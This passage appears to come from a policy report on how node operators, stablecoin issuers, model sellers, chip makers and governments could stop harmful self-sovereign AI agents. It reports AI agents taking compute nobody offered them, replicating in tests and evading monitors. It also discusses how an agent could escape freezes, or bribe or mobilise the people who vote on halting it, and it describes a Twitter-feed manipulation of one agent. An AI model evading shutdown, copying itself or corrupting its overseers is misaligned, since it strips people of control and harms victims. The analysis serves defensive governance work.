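The volunteers kept the agent out without a vote or an emergency procedure, because a newcomer to DN42 stays outside until somebody lets it in. Most compute networks, by contrast, accept any customer who can pay. DN42 also has a single registry, so its administrators could refuse on everyone's behalf, much as a single scheduler could. Registering might not have got the agent any further. Another agent had registered correctly two months earlier, but its network never appeared in DN42's routing tables.

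Refusing the agent access did not stop its computing, which ran on Amazon's machines until its owner intervened because of the bill. A self-sovereign agent would have had no owner to intervene, but it would have had to pay the bill itself. If all the charges came from that one day, the agent was spending about $270 an hour, which would soon bankrupt most agents that pay their costs from their own earnings.

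### Can agents obtain computing and copy themselves?

The DN42 agent used its owner's account, so that case shows only that an agent can rent machines when someone gives it the means. Researchers have tested the other steps separately. In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute divided self-replication into 20 families of tasks, which covered obtaining money, computing power and a model's weights, and setting up a lasting copy. With ten attempts at each task, the best model succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of the 20 when limited to the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud machines but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies.

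The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reported a success rate of about 60% on its self-replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023. Researchers at Fudan University found in 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could start a working copy of themselves without human help. The systems already had access to their own weights. Getting that access is one of the main obstacles for models that companies keep private, but not for open-weight models.

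All of these tests took place in controlled settings, and models have become much more capable since, so the results are better read as a minimum for what today's models could do than as a current measurement. ROME, by contrast, took computing power that nobody had offered it, and it did so outside any test for that behaviour. However, the researchers did not report that it copied itself anywhere.

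For an agent, earning enough to pay for a computer may be harder than renting one. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who reported that an agent made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a model maker's estimate that its system costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that price, a week of continuous work costs $168, so the blogging agent would barely have covered its costs even with no other expenses, and running a second copy would have cost another $168.

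Some markets don't have the identity checks that hindered models in 2025. On Akash, an order comes from a blockchain account with a deposit. Qu and colleagues report that OpenRouter and AI/ML API, which sell access to models, accept cryptocurrency, as do some new cloud services. An agent that could not open an account with a large cloud company might therefore still be able to rent computers from strangers if it had the money.

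## Which smaller groups could act faster than the node operators?

An agent that rents machines from strangers may still rely on companies that can cut it off. These companies don't need anyone else's agreement, so they can act within minutes of deciding to. But each controls only one of the things the agent uses, and the agent can often do without it.

| Who | What they can cut off | Which agents would be unaffected |
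|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Its own tokens, in any account | Those that hold ether, bitcoin or another coin without an issuer |
| Exchange | Money that it keeps for customers | Those that hold their own keys and trade through smart contracts |
| Bridge operator | Transfers between chains | Those that stay on one chain or use another bridge |
| Model seller | Answers from its models | Those that run an open-weight model |
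| Social platform | Contact with an audience | Those that earn money without one |
| Chip maker | Proof that a TEE is genuine | Those that never have to prove what they run |

### Tether acts, Circle hesitates

Tether, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDT, can add any account to a blacklist in the token's smart contract, which stops the owner from moving the account's USDT. On 11 January 2026 it froze more than $182 million in five accounts on the Tron blockchain after a law enforcement request, according to The Block's *Tether freezes $182 million in USDT tied to five Tron addresses* (2026). Sandmark (2026) counted $339 million in 19 accounts, which Tether blocked over six and a half hours on 10 January. By either count, Tether alone froze more than Sui's validators did after the Cetus theft. We can't tell from either count how long Tether took to respond to the request.

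Tether routinely freezes tokens by blacklisting accounts. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, reports that Tether blacklisted 4,858 accounts in twelve months, about 13 a day, and has only ever taken 3.6% of blacklisted accounts off the list. Tether can also destroy the tokens it has frozen, and in 2025 it destroyed more than half of them. Validators need a hard fork to take an owner's money.

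Circle, which issues USDC, freezes much less. The Block cites a December 2025 estimate that the value of USDT freezes was about 30 times that of USDC freezes. Circle's reluctance drew heavy criticism after 1 April 2026, when thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on Solana, and exchanged most of it for USDC. They left the USDC in several accounts for one to three hours, according to a researcher quoted in Unchained's *Circle Faces Backlash for Failing to Freeze Stolen USDC*. The investigator ZachXBT told ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, that the thieves then sent about 232 million USDC to Ethereum in more than 100 transactions over six hours.

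The thieves used Circle's bridge, so Circle could have frozen the tokens or stopped the transfers, but it did neither. The money left Solana at an average of about $640,000 a minute. At that rate, a freeze one hour after the first transfer would have saved more than $190 million.

Fortune (2026) reports that Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, objected to a private company freezing users' money at its own discretion. *Circle Defends Limited Role in $285 Million Crypto Hack, Citing Legal Boundaries* (Kirui, 2026) reports that the company also cited legal limits on its role. Critics say its inaction was part of a pattern. ZachXBT has listed 15 such cases since 2022, including one in which he says Circle had 30 to 45 minutes to freeze $45 million and did not. A former Drift trader has filed a class action over the theft. DL News (2026) reports that smaller companies froze some of the stolen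 money, leaving the thieves with about $230 million of the $295 million that it says Drift lost.

Either issuer would have less reason to act against a harmful agent than against the Drift thieves, unless a victim or the police could show which accounts belonged to the agent. The agent could also avoid both issuers by keeping its savings in ether, but if its bills were in dollars, it could run out of money if the price of ether fell.

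### Exchanges and bridges

An exchange holds its customers' coins in its own accounts and keeps a private record of who owns what. It can freeze a customer's money by changing that record, but only if the money has been deposited there. In April 2022, a month after the theft from the Ronin bridge, Binance recovered $5.8 million that the thieves had spread over 86 accounts there, less than 1% of what they had taken. Exchanges matter most to people who want to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, which an agent that pays for its computing in cryptocurrency doesn't need to do.

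A bridge operator can trap money on one chain by refusing to pay out on the other, while everyone else on the first chain can still trade. Elem and Talmon list a freeze by the board of the Gnosis bridge in November 2025, the month of the Balancer theft. The Cronos attacker needed 98 minutes to send money out through a bridge, so an alert bridge operator who could refuse payouts might have kept most of that money on Cronos before the validators halted the chain.

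But bridges compete for customers, and some have no single operator. An agent that one bridge turned away could try THORChain, whose operators could not keep ether trading halted for even a day in February 2025.

### Chains with a freeze list

Bybit (2025) used AI and manual checks to find the 16 blockchains that can already freeze accounts and the 19 that could easily add the function. Together they make up about a fifth of the 166 it examined. Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues* describes three kinds of freeze list:

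- A public list within the chain's software. Developers add an account by releasing a new version, which node operators then install.
- A private list in a settings file on each node. Operators can edit it themselves.
- A list in a smart contract on the chain. Whoever controls the contract can change it.

The kind of list therefore affects how many people have to act. Many operators still have to make the same change to a settings file, whereas one administrator might be able to update a contract for the whole chain.

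ForkLog lists BNB Chain, Sui, Aptos and Linea among the 16 chains, and Cosmos, THORChain and Arbitrum among the 19. Arbitrum's emergency council froze stolen ether five months after Bybit published its results. Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana are in neither group. An agent could read the same lists when deciding where to keep its savings.

It could not rely on them completely. Sonic and Gnosis Chain are in neither group, yet both froze a thief's money in the month the scan came out. A chain without a freeze function can add one quickly if its operators want it badly enough.

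### Model sellers and social platforms

OpenAI took four days after the alert about the Hugging Face attack to shut down the models involved. It has since changed its procedure, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An AI monitor now reads the reasoning that OpenAI's agents write and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

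A quick response is of little use if the monitor misses the behaviour. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight in all ten. These results come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. A harmful agent that bought answers as an ordinary customer might be even harder to recognise, because the seller would see its requests but not necessarily what it did with the answers.

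Other companies sell kill switches for agents that run inside a business. With MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, an operator can stop one request, one agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the agent's credentials. This works when the business issued the credentials, but it would not block a blockchain key that the agent had generated itself.

Governments can also make a seller cut off many customers at once. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that US export controls temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic in June 2026. The block would not have affected an agent running an open-weight model on rented machines.

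Social platforms can suspend an account without warning. In June 2025, X suspended the account of ElizaOS, a project whose software many cryptocurrency agents use. The suspension cut the project off from its audience, but anyone who already had the software could keep running it. Suspending an agent's own account would have little effect if the agent trades only with other programs.

### Chip makers' certificates

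Chip makers issue the certificates that remote attestation relies on. Intel, for example, issues certificates for individual processors and publishes a list of those it has revoked. If Intel revoked the certificate of the processor hosting an agent, anyone who checked the list would stop trusting that processor's attestations.

The agent's program would keep running, and its memory would stay sealed. The agent would have trouble only when it had to prove that its machine had a valid certificate. For example, some networks keep an agent's keys in a separate service that releases them only to a machine with such a certificate. An agent that relied on this service could not get its keys back after a restart until it moved to another machine.

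Revocation would be poorly suited to stopping one program, because the certificate belongs to the processor. Every other customer with a sealed job on that machine would lose their proof too, and the agent could rent a new machine within minutes. Revocation might also take days or weeks to have its full effect, since services that check the revocation list may rely on saved copies. Chip makers designed it for stolen keys and security flaws, and there is no well-known case of a chip maker using it because of what a customer's program did.

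### Conficker: ten weeks to organise

Companies have acted together against software on machines they did not own. One target was Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008 onwards. Each infected computer generated a list of 250 internet domain names every day and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could generate the same list and had to register only one name on it to send instructions, so the defenders had to register or block all 250.

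They could do this because researchers had worked out how the worm generated its lists of domain names. Registries, the organisations that keep the records for endings such as .com or .cn, controlled those names. *Conficker Working Group* (Rendon Group, 2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, and *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describe how the registries worked with Microsoft, security researchers and ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names.

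| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2008 | The worm appears |
| January 2009 | A few researchers register names, partly at their own expense |
| 3 February | Registries, Microsoft, ICANN and others meet in Atlanta |
| 12 February | The group goes public, with the next ten days' names already registered |
| 20 February | Microsoft receives reports of a new version, which will use 50,000 names a day from 1 April |
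| 10 and 17 March | The group misses two names, and more machines upgrade to the new version |
| 1 April | The group blocks all the names, and nothing happens |
| 8 April | A further version spreads directly between infected machines |

The defenders therefore took 74 days to organise, although most of the core members already knew one another. They worked much faster after that. In March they contacted more than 100 national registries, most of which cooperated. China's registry had agreed quickly in February, but some others wanted a court order. Piscitello points out that even waiting one day for a court can hinder the response when the list changes daily. By late March the group's main mailing list had at least 300 members, and some of them worried that the worm's author was reading it.

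Despite the group's work, nearly a million computers upgraded to the new version. Each would try only 500 of the 50,000 daily names, so about 1% of them would have contacted any given name that the defenders missed that day. The larger list made the author's messages harder to block but also less reliable. The new version could also pass updates between infected computers, which no registry could prevent. Piscitello concludes that blocking names does not scale.

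The group also never removed the worm. Conficker accepted only code signed by its author, so the defenders could not use the domain names they had captured to tell it to delete itself. They had to persuade millions of owners to clean their computers. About seven million computers were still infected in October 2009. *Post-mortem of a Zombie*, a study of the cleanup, found that nearly a million were still infected six years after the defenders cut off the worm's instructions, although the attackers had long since abandoned them.

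Conficker mostly sat idle without instructions, so blocking its messages prevented most of the harm. A self-sovereign agent makes its own plans and would keep operating even if its messages were blocked. Registries could take down its website or make it harder for its copies to find one another through domain names, but the copies could leave messages in a smart contract instead.

### What governments have proposed

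Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US Congress. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models from answering, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after certain incidents, including a loss of control or unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage.

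A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it, which is slow compared with most blockchain thefts. An order from the department could work faster, because the company would have to comply as soon as practicable, even if it asked the department to reconsider. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill has not become law. In late November 2026 it was still before the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take office in January.

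It would not apply to an agent with no company behind it. It covers only businesses that offer others a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year, so the owner of a rented computer would not qualify. If an agent paid a large company for its model's answers, the department could cut the agent off by having the company suspend the account. But an order to the developer of an open-weight model would not affect copies that other people had downloaded. The department could widen the definitions each year, though this would not give a developer any control over those copies.

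The bill might not have covered even the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast notes that the attack began inside a test with an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Another bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, also deals with AI developers.

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, went further by suggesting AI chips that stop working without valid authorisation, according to Axios. This would work on an agent without an owner, because the chip itself would stop. But somebody would still have to find the right chip or shut down many innocent customers' chips along with it. The think tank also wants countries with access to cutting-edge chips to coordinate so that all such chips have the mechanism. Until then, an agent could use chips without it, including those already in service.

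The most drastic options need no company's cooperation either. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world and poses a catastrophic threat:

- A nuclear explosion high above the Earth, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics over a wide area.
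- A shutdown of the global internet.
- Specialised AI tools.

Vermeer chose options that one government could in principle use alone and at short notice. The first two would also harm everyone around the agent. An internet shutdown would cut the agent off from its money and customers, but it would also disconnect hospitals and banks, and the agent could keep running on a disconnected machine. No government would shut down the internet to stop an agent that was defrauding people of a few million dollars.

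Officials would also have to know what they were fighting. RAND ran an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. According to RAND's full report, they did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second round, set about a week after the first. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's summary of the exercise, lists identifying who was behind the attack among the main things participants needed before they could shape an international response.

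## Should node operators hold this power, and how could it be limited?

Node operators who can stop a harmful agent can use the same means against a harmless one, or against a person. The people who build and study these agents disagree about whether node operators should have this power.

### The case for neutrality

Infrastructure companies usually aren't held responsible for what their customers do. Hu and Rong compare the owner of an undersea cable with a highway authority, which isn't responsible for where drivers are going. They find a similar excuse at every layer of infrastructure that an agent runs on. An internet provider, for instance, can't read encrypted traffic.

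This excuse is weaker for validators, because they can read every transaction on a public ledger. THORChain's defenders had a better argument for neutrality, that operators who can block a thief can block anyone. Elem and Talmon list a $107 million freeze that the issuer of the WLFI token imposed on the entrepreneur Justin Sun, so issuers don't use freezes only against anonymous hackers.

Emergency powers also tend to outlast emergencies. Elem and Talmon point out that Israel has repeatedly renewed its general state of emergency since 1948, partly because other legal provisions depend on it. A freeze function that validators added to stop one agent would probably stay in the software afterward.

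Neutrality relies on someone else to deal with the harm. When one person defrauds another, a neutral network can leave the matter to the courts. But nobody can sue or imprison an agent, and a self-sovereign agent may have no owner to pursue instead. If the operators also refuse to act, its victims may have no remedy.

### Intervention within fixed limits

Elem and Talmon suggest that blockchains borrow the principles constitutions use to limit emergency powers. An intervention should be a last resort, follow an explicit rule, be proportionate to the threat and serve only to end it. For an agent, this might mean letting validators freeze a named account for a week on published evidence, but not take the money in it.

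Elem and Talmon also want networks to publish their criteria before any incident. In January 2026 Friederike Ernst, a co-founder of Gnosis, listed factors that the core team might consider, such as the type of attack and the share of the chain's deposits affected. Elem and Talmon proposed turning these factors into thresholds and a weighted score. These criteria suit thefts from applications on the chain, but an agent that blackmailed people by email might affect none of the chain's deposits and score close to zero.

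It also matters who authorised the power. When Bybit reported that the blockchain VeChain had a hidden freeze function, VeChain objected that its validators enforce a blocklist that the community approved by vote in December 2019, after a theft. The owner of a blocked account can't spend the money either way, but when the community has approved the power, other users can see where it came from and have a way to withdraw it.

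Nobody knows how well such limits would hold if a government or a rich victim pressed operators to exceed them. One encouraging case is StakeWise, a staking service that lost tokens in the Balancer theft. Its seven-member emergency group, which included only one person from the core team, destroyed the stolen tokens in the thief's account and issued replacements to an account under the community's control, recovering $20.7 million. The team then called a vote on giving up the power. Giving it up may reassure users, but StakeWise would then be unable to recover tokens this way after another theft.

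### Identities for agents

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that banning all self-sovereign agents would make matters worse, because agents that could not earn money legally would turn to crime, much as the war on drugs aggravated the harms of the drug trade. Ball would instead give every agent a permanent identifier, like a US Social Security number. The identifier would lead either to the person responsible for the agent or to a record that no one was responsible for it. Businesses could then refuse agents that had committed crimes and freeze their assets, and still serve the rest.

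Ball wants limits on the scheme as well. People should still be able to speak anonymously online, but not to rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. Agents without a responsible human should face extra obstacles in the physical world, for example when they try to buy houses or operate bulldozers.

One version would attach the identifier to the model, so that crimes by some agents could lead to a ban on every self-sovereign agent running the same model. Ball thinks this would encourage the agents that do AI companies' research to align their successors well. A ban would also punish many agents that had done nothing wrong, especially if they used a popular open-weight model.

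Simpler schemes have already been proposed. Hu and colleagues describe ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard with separate blockchain registries for agents' identities, client feedback and checks on agents' work. Another proposal, Know Your Agent, would give each agent a trust score and let compute networks restrict or expel agents whose scores fell too low.

An agent with a bad record could abandon its identity and register again. To prevent this, registration would have to require something substantial, such as a large deposit or a guarantee from a person who would be liable for the agent. Almost all sellers would also have to require identification, because an agent needs only one willing host. Ball admits that nobody is close to building such a system and doubts that the United States could do it.

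### What the developers think

Hu and colleagues' interviewees valued agents that nobody could tamper with, but several also wanted a way to intervene. A developer at an organisation that studies blockchain risks warned that agents could set themselves harmful goals, and likened the danger to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database." A developer at a cloud provider wanted human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions. The creator of a social app suggested a group that would co-sign an agent's upgrades and could freeze the agent if necessary. Agents on that app already publish posts that break the community's norms and that nobody can delete.

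Unstoppable agents are risky even when nobody means harm, because language models make mistakes. A TEE protects an agent's program from its host but not from what the agent reads. In the Spore.fun experiment, people filled one agent's Twitter feed with posts about a token until the agent mistook the token for its own. The maker of an ordinary agent could pause it and correct its memory. If nobody can do this, the agent may keep acting on the mistake.

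However, builders have a reason to leave out a kill switch. Hu and colleagues observe that it defeats the purpose of an agent that people trust because no human controls it. But depositors mainly fear that the maker will take their money. A key that could pause the agent's spending, but not move the money or block withdrawals, would preserve most of their protection against such theft.

Liability may also discourage builders from keeping an off switch. One developer told Hu and colleagues that the team was legally responsible for an agent because the team controlled whether it ran, even though someone else had launched the agent's coin. If the law ties responsibility to control, builders can try to avoid liability by giving up control. A law that held people responsible for releasing an agent nobody could stop would remove this incentive. Ball thinks deliberate releases may one day be crimes.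 He has met people, some with considerable resources, who say they plan to release swarms of self-sovereign agents.

Such people would not install a switch voluntarily. Hu and Rong note that anyone can deploy an agent on these networks without approval, so inspectors have no chance to examine it first. They suggest research into commitments that builders could write into an agent's code and prove to outsiders. Remote attestation could provide part of the proof by showing that an agent runs a published program with a pause function. Hu and Rong also suggest studying economic pressure, since even an agent that nobody can command must buy computing and attract funds. They don't offer a worked-out design for either approach.

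### Four designs compared

| Design | What it fixes | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| A council with a narrow mandate | Votes that take days | Bribery, outside pressure, and harms that the mandate doesn't cover |
| A pause power that expires | Permanent control by a few people | Flaws that come to light after the deadline |
| A check before execution | Damage done before anyone can react | Harms that no written rule describes |
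| Permission that lapses unless renewed | Operators who do nothing | Accidental shutdowns |

A mandate can limit what operators may do as well as when they may do it. The emergency council of the exchange Curve can stop new token rewards and pause a reserve that supports its stablecoin, but it cannot block deposits or withdrawals, so even a corrupt council could not use these powers to trap customers' money. Liqwid, a lending service, lets two groups pause its markets. If price data fail, its core team can use a switch that needs one signature and should stop the markets within 5 to 15 minutes. A separate group of guardians can pause them with four signatures.

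An application's council can also act on several blockchains, which a single chain's validators can't do. When thieves attacked the lending service Radiant Capital in October 2024, its council paused the markets on three chains. The attack ended 1 hour and 54 minutes after it began, but the thieves still took about $50 million.

The theft from Balancer in November 2025 tested pause powers that expire. Attackers used a rounding error to drain more than $100 million on nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Balancer keeps tokens in pools that traders exchange against. It could pause each affected pool only for a fixed period after launch, so that users would eventually not have to trust anyone with that power. ForkLog reports that the main losses were in version 5 pools, whose pause period had ended.

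The newer version 6 pools were still within their pause period. According to Rekt News' *Balancer*, a monitoring service triggered emergency controls within 20 minutes of the first alert, and every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause was frozen a minute later. Since both versions had the same flaw, the older pools' expired deadline probably explains much of the difference in losses. On Berachain, one of the nine chains, validators resorted to halting the whole network.

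The deadline rested on the assumption that code was safe once it had run long enough without trouble. Elem and Talmon recommend that a pause power end only after the code passes specific tests, such as a mathematical proof that it works as intended or a long period in which paid bug hunters find nothing serious. This would help with fixed code, but an agent that rewrites its own methods may behave differently after passing any test. It would be safer to keep the power and limit the terms of the people who hold it. Elem and Talmon also suggest this, through councils that need regular reauthorisation.

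Checks before execution would work even if nobody noticed an attack. The filter on Linea, for example, can block any single transaction that would turn a healthy loan into one that lenders can seize. A badly written rule would still block honest customers, so Elem and Talmon's claim that such a filter produces no false positives is true only in the sense that it applies the rules exactly as written. An agent could also pay for a fraud campaign without breaking any rule of this kind.

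In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes a broader check, in which an independent body would verify an agent's work before the agent took any irreversible action. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which promotes a network built on this idea, and illustrates the proposal with a hypothetical case. Waiting for verification might be acceptable for large payments, but it would make an agent that trades every few seconds unworkable.

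### Renew or stop

With a renewable permission, an agent stops unless people regularly agree to let it continue. Spore.fun has a similar rule. One of its developers told Hu and colleagues that the server stops running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. This removes unpopular agents but would spare an agent running a profitable fraud. A rule aimed at harm would need people to judge the agent's conduct.

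Suppose an agent needs signatures from four of seven reviewers at each renewal, and each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of missing a renewal. The chance that too few sign is then about 0.27% per renewal.

| Renewal | Average time the agent keeps running after reviewers turn against it | Chance of at least one accidental stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 12 hours | 63% |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 13% |
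| Monthly | 15 days | 3% |

Weekly renewal would be too slow to stop a theft but reasonable for an agent that causes damage gradually. Accidental stops would matter less if a late signature could restart the agent.

The timer has to run where the agent can't alter it, such as on a separate service that withholds the agent's keys when permission lapses. Even then, the agent could earn money in a second account with its own key and use that money to run a copy without the timer. Renewal therefore suits agents whose builders want oversight, or networks that refuse to serve agents without a timer.

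### What EU law requires

Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act already requires smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to include a way to end or interrupt them safely. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists this requirement along with others, including access controls and records of transactions and code. The text reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX makes the application's vendor responsible or, if there is none, whoever deploys such contracts for others as a business. It places no such duty on validators, and the rule would not cover a contract that an agent uses only to trade or raise money.

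The European Commission has proposed deleting Article 36 in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Benifei (2026), in *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs*, quotes the Commission's view that terms such as "robustness" are unclear and that the off switch is "potentially incompatible" with public blockchains built on immutable ledgers. Benifei, who drafted the European Parliament committee's opinion, agrees that the law needs to be clearer but wants to keep the article as a minimum safeguard.

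The Commission's technical objection seems overstated. Even on an immutable ledger, a contract can include a switch from the start, as Balancer's pools did. The requirement instead conflicts with the promise that nobody will have control.

Article 36 had not been amended by early December 2026. Member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position is only a mandate for negotiations, and Parliament was expected to settle its own in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Another part of the package, which postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, had already taken effect in July.

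### When the alarm is false

Even an accurate detector would flag mostly harmless agents if harmful ones were rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a network has 100,000 agents, of which 100 are harmful, and that a detector flags 95% of the harmful agents and 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 harmful agents and 999 harmless ones.

| | Agents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
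| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 |

Of the 1,094 flagged agents, 95, or about 9%, are harmful. If operators froze every flagged account, they would freeze more than ten harmless agents for each harmful one. If each wrongful freeze cost its victim $2,000, the freezes would be worthwhile only if stopping a harmful agent prevented more than about $21,000 of damage on average.

Operators could reduce the harm from false alarms by freezing flagged accounts for an hour while reviewers checked them, and extending the freeze only if the reviewers confirmed the alarm. If reviewers were as accurate as the detector and made independent mistakes, they would confirm about 90 of the harmful agents and 10 of the harmless ones. If an hour's freeze cost a harmless agent $10, the total cost to harmless agents would fall from about $2 million to about $30,000. However, five more harmful agents would escape, and reviewers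 would have to check more than a thousand cases within the hour.

The mistakes might not be independent, though. A reviewer and the detector could both suspect an agent for the same innocent reason, such as its use of a mixer. Someone could also deliberately cause a false alarm, for example by sending stolen coins to a competitor's agent. The lending service MakerDAO had a mechanism for shutting down its whole system but later abandoned it. Elem and Talmon cite the risk of malicious triggering as one reason such mechanisms are hard to maintain.

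These problems are smaller after a large theft. The evidence of harm is much stronger when software detects that $100 million is missing than when it detects that an agent's payments are unusual, so the power to freeze accounts after a theft is easier to defend than the power to freeze accounts that look suspicious.

### When the agent buys the vote

An agent with money could try to control the people who decide whether to halt it. Elem and Talmon cite research attributing more than $300 million in losses at online organisations to borrowed votes, manipulation and coercion. The purchased vote on Neutron cost $20,199. An agent that buys voting tokens may also recover some of the cost by selling them afterwards.

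Large networks are harder to buy. By Halataei's count, an agent would need more than 22 million ether to own half of Ethereum's stake, even if it bought all of that stake from existing validators. But if validators with only 55% of the stake wanted to exclude the agent, it would have to win over just 5% of the total, or about 2.2 million ether. Bribing the owners would probably be cheaper than buying them out, because they would keep their ether.

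The agent might not have to pay them. Two of the people Hu and colleagues interviewed worried that agents with wallets and social media accounts could quickly mobilise people and money. People who own an agent's token also have a financial reason to keep it running, which would give them a conflict of interest if they held votes in the network.

A small council is cheaper to corrupt, and raising the number of signatures protects it against only one kind of corruption. If a council has n members and needs k signatures to freeze an account, an enemy of the agent needs k members to force a wrongful freeze. The agent can block a justified freeze by persuading n − k + 1 members not to sign. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so making one kind of corruption harder makes the other easier. A council of seven has these options:

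| Signatures needed to freeze | Members needed to force a wrongful freeze | Members needed to block a justified one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |

A low threshold suits a one-hour freeze, because a mistake does little damage and the agent would have to corrupt almost every operator to prevent the freeze. Taking the money permanently should require more operators to agree.

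Renewable permission makes bribery harder to hide. A council member who takes a bribe to block a freeze can stay silent, which looks the same as being asleep or unconvinced. If the agent instead needed four members to sign every week for it to keep running, and they signed on a public ledger, anyone could see who had let it continue.
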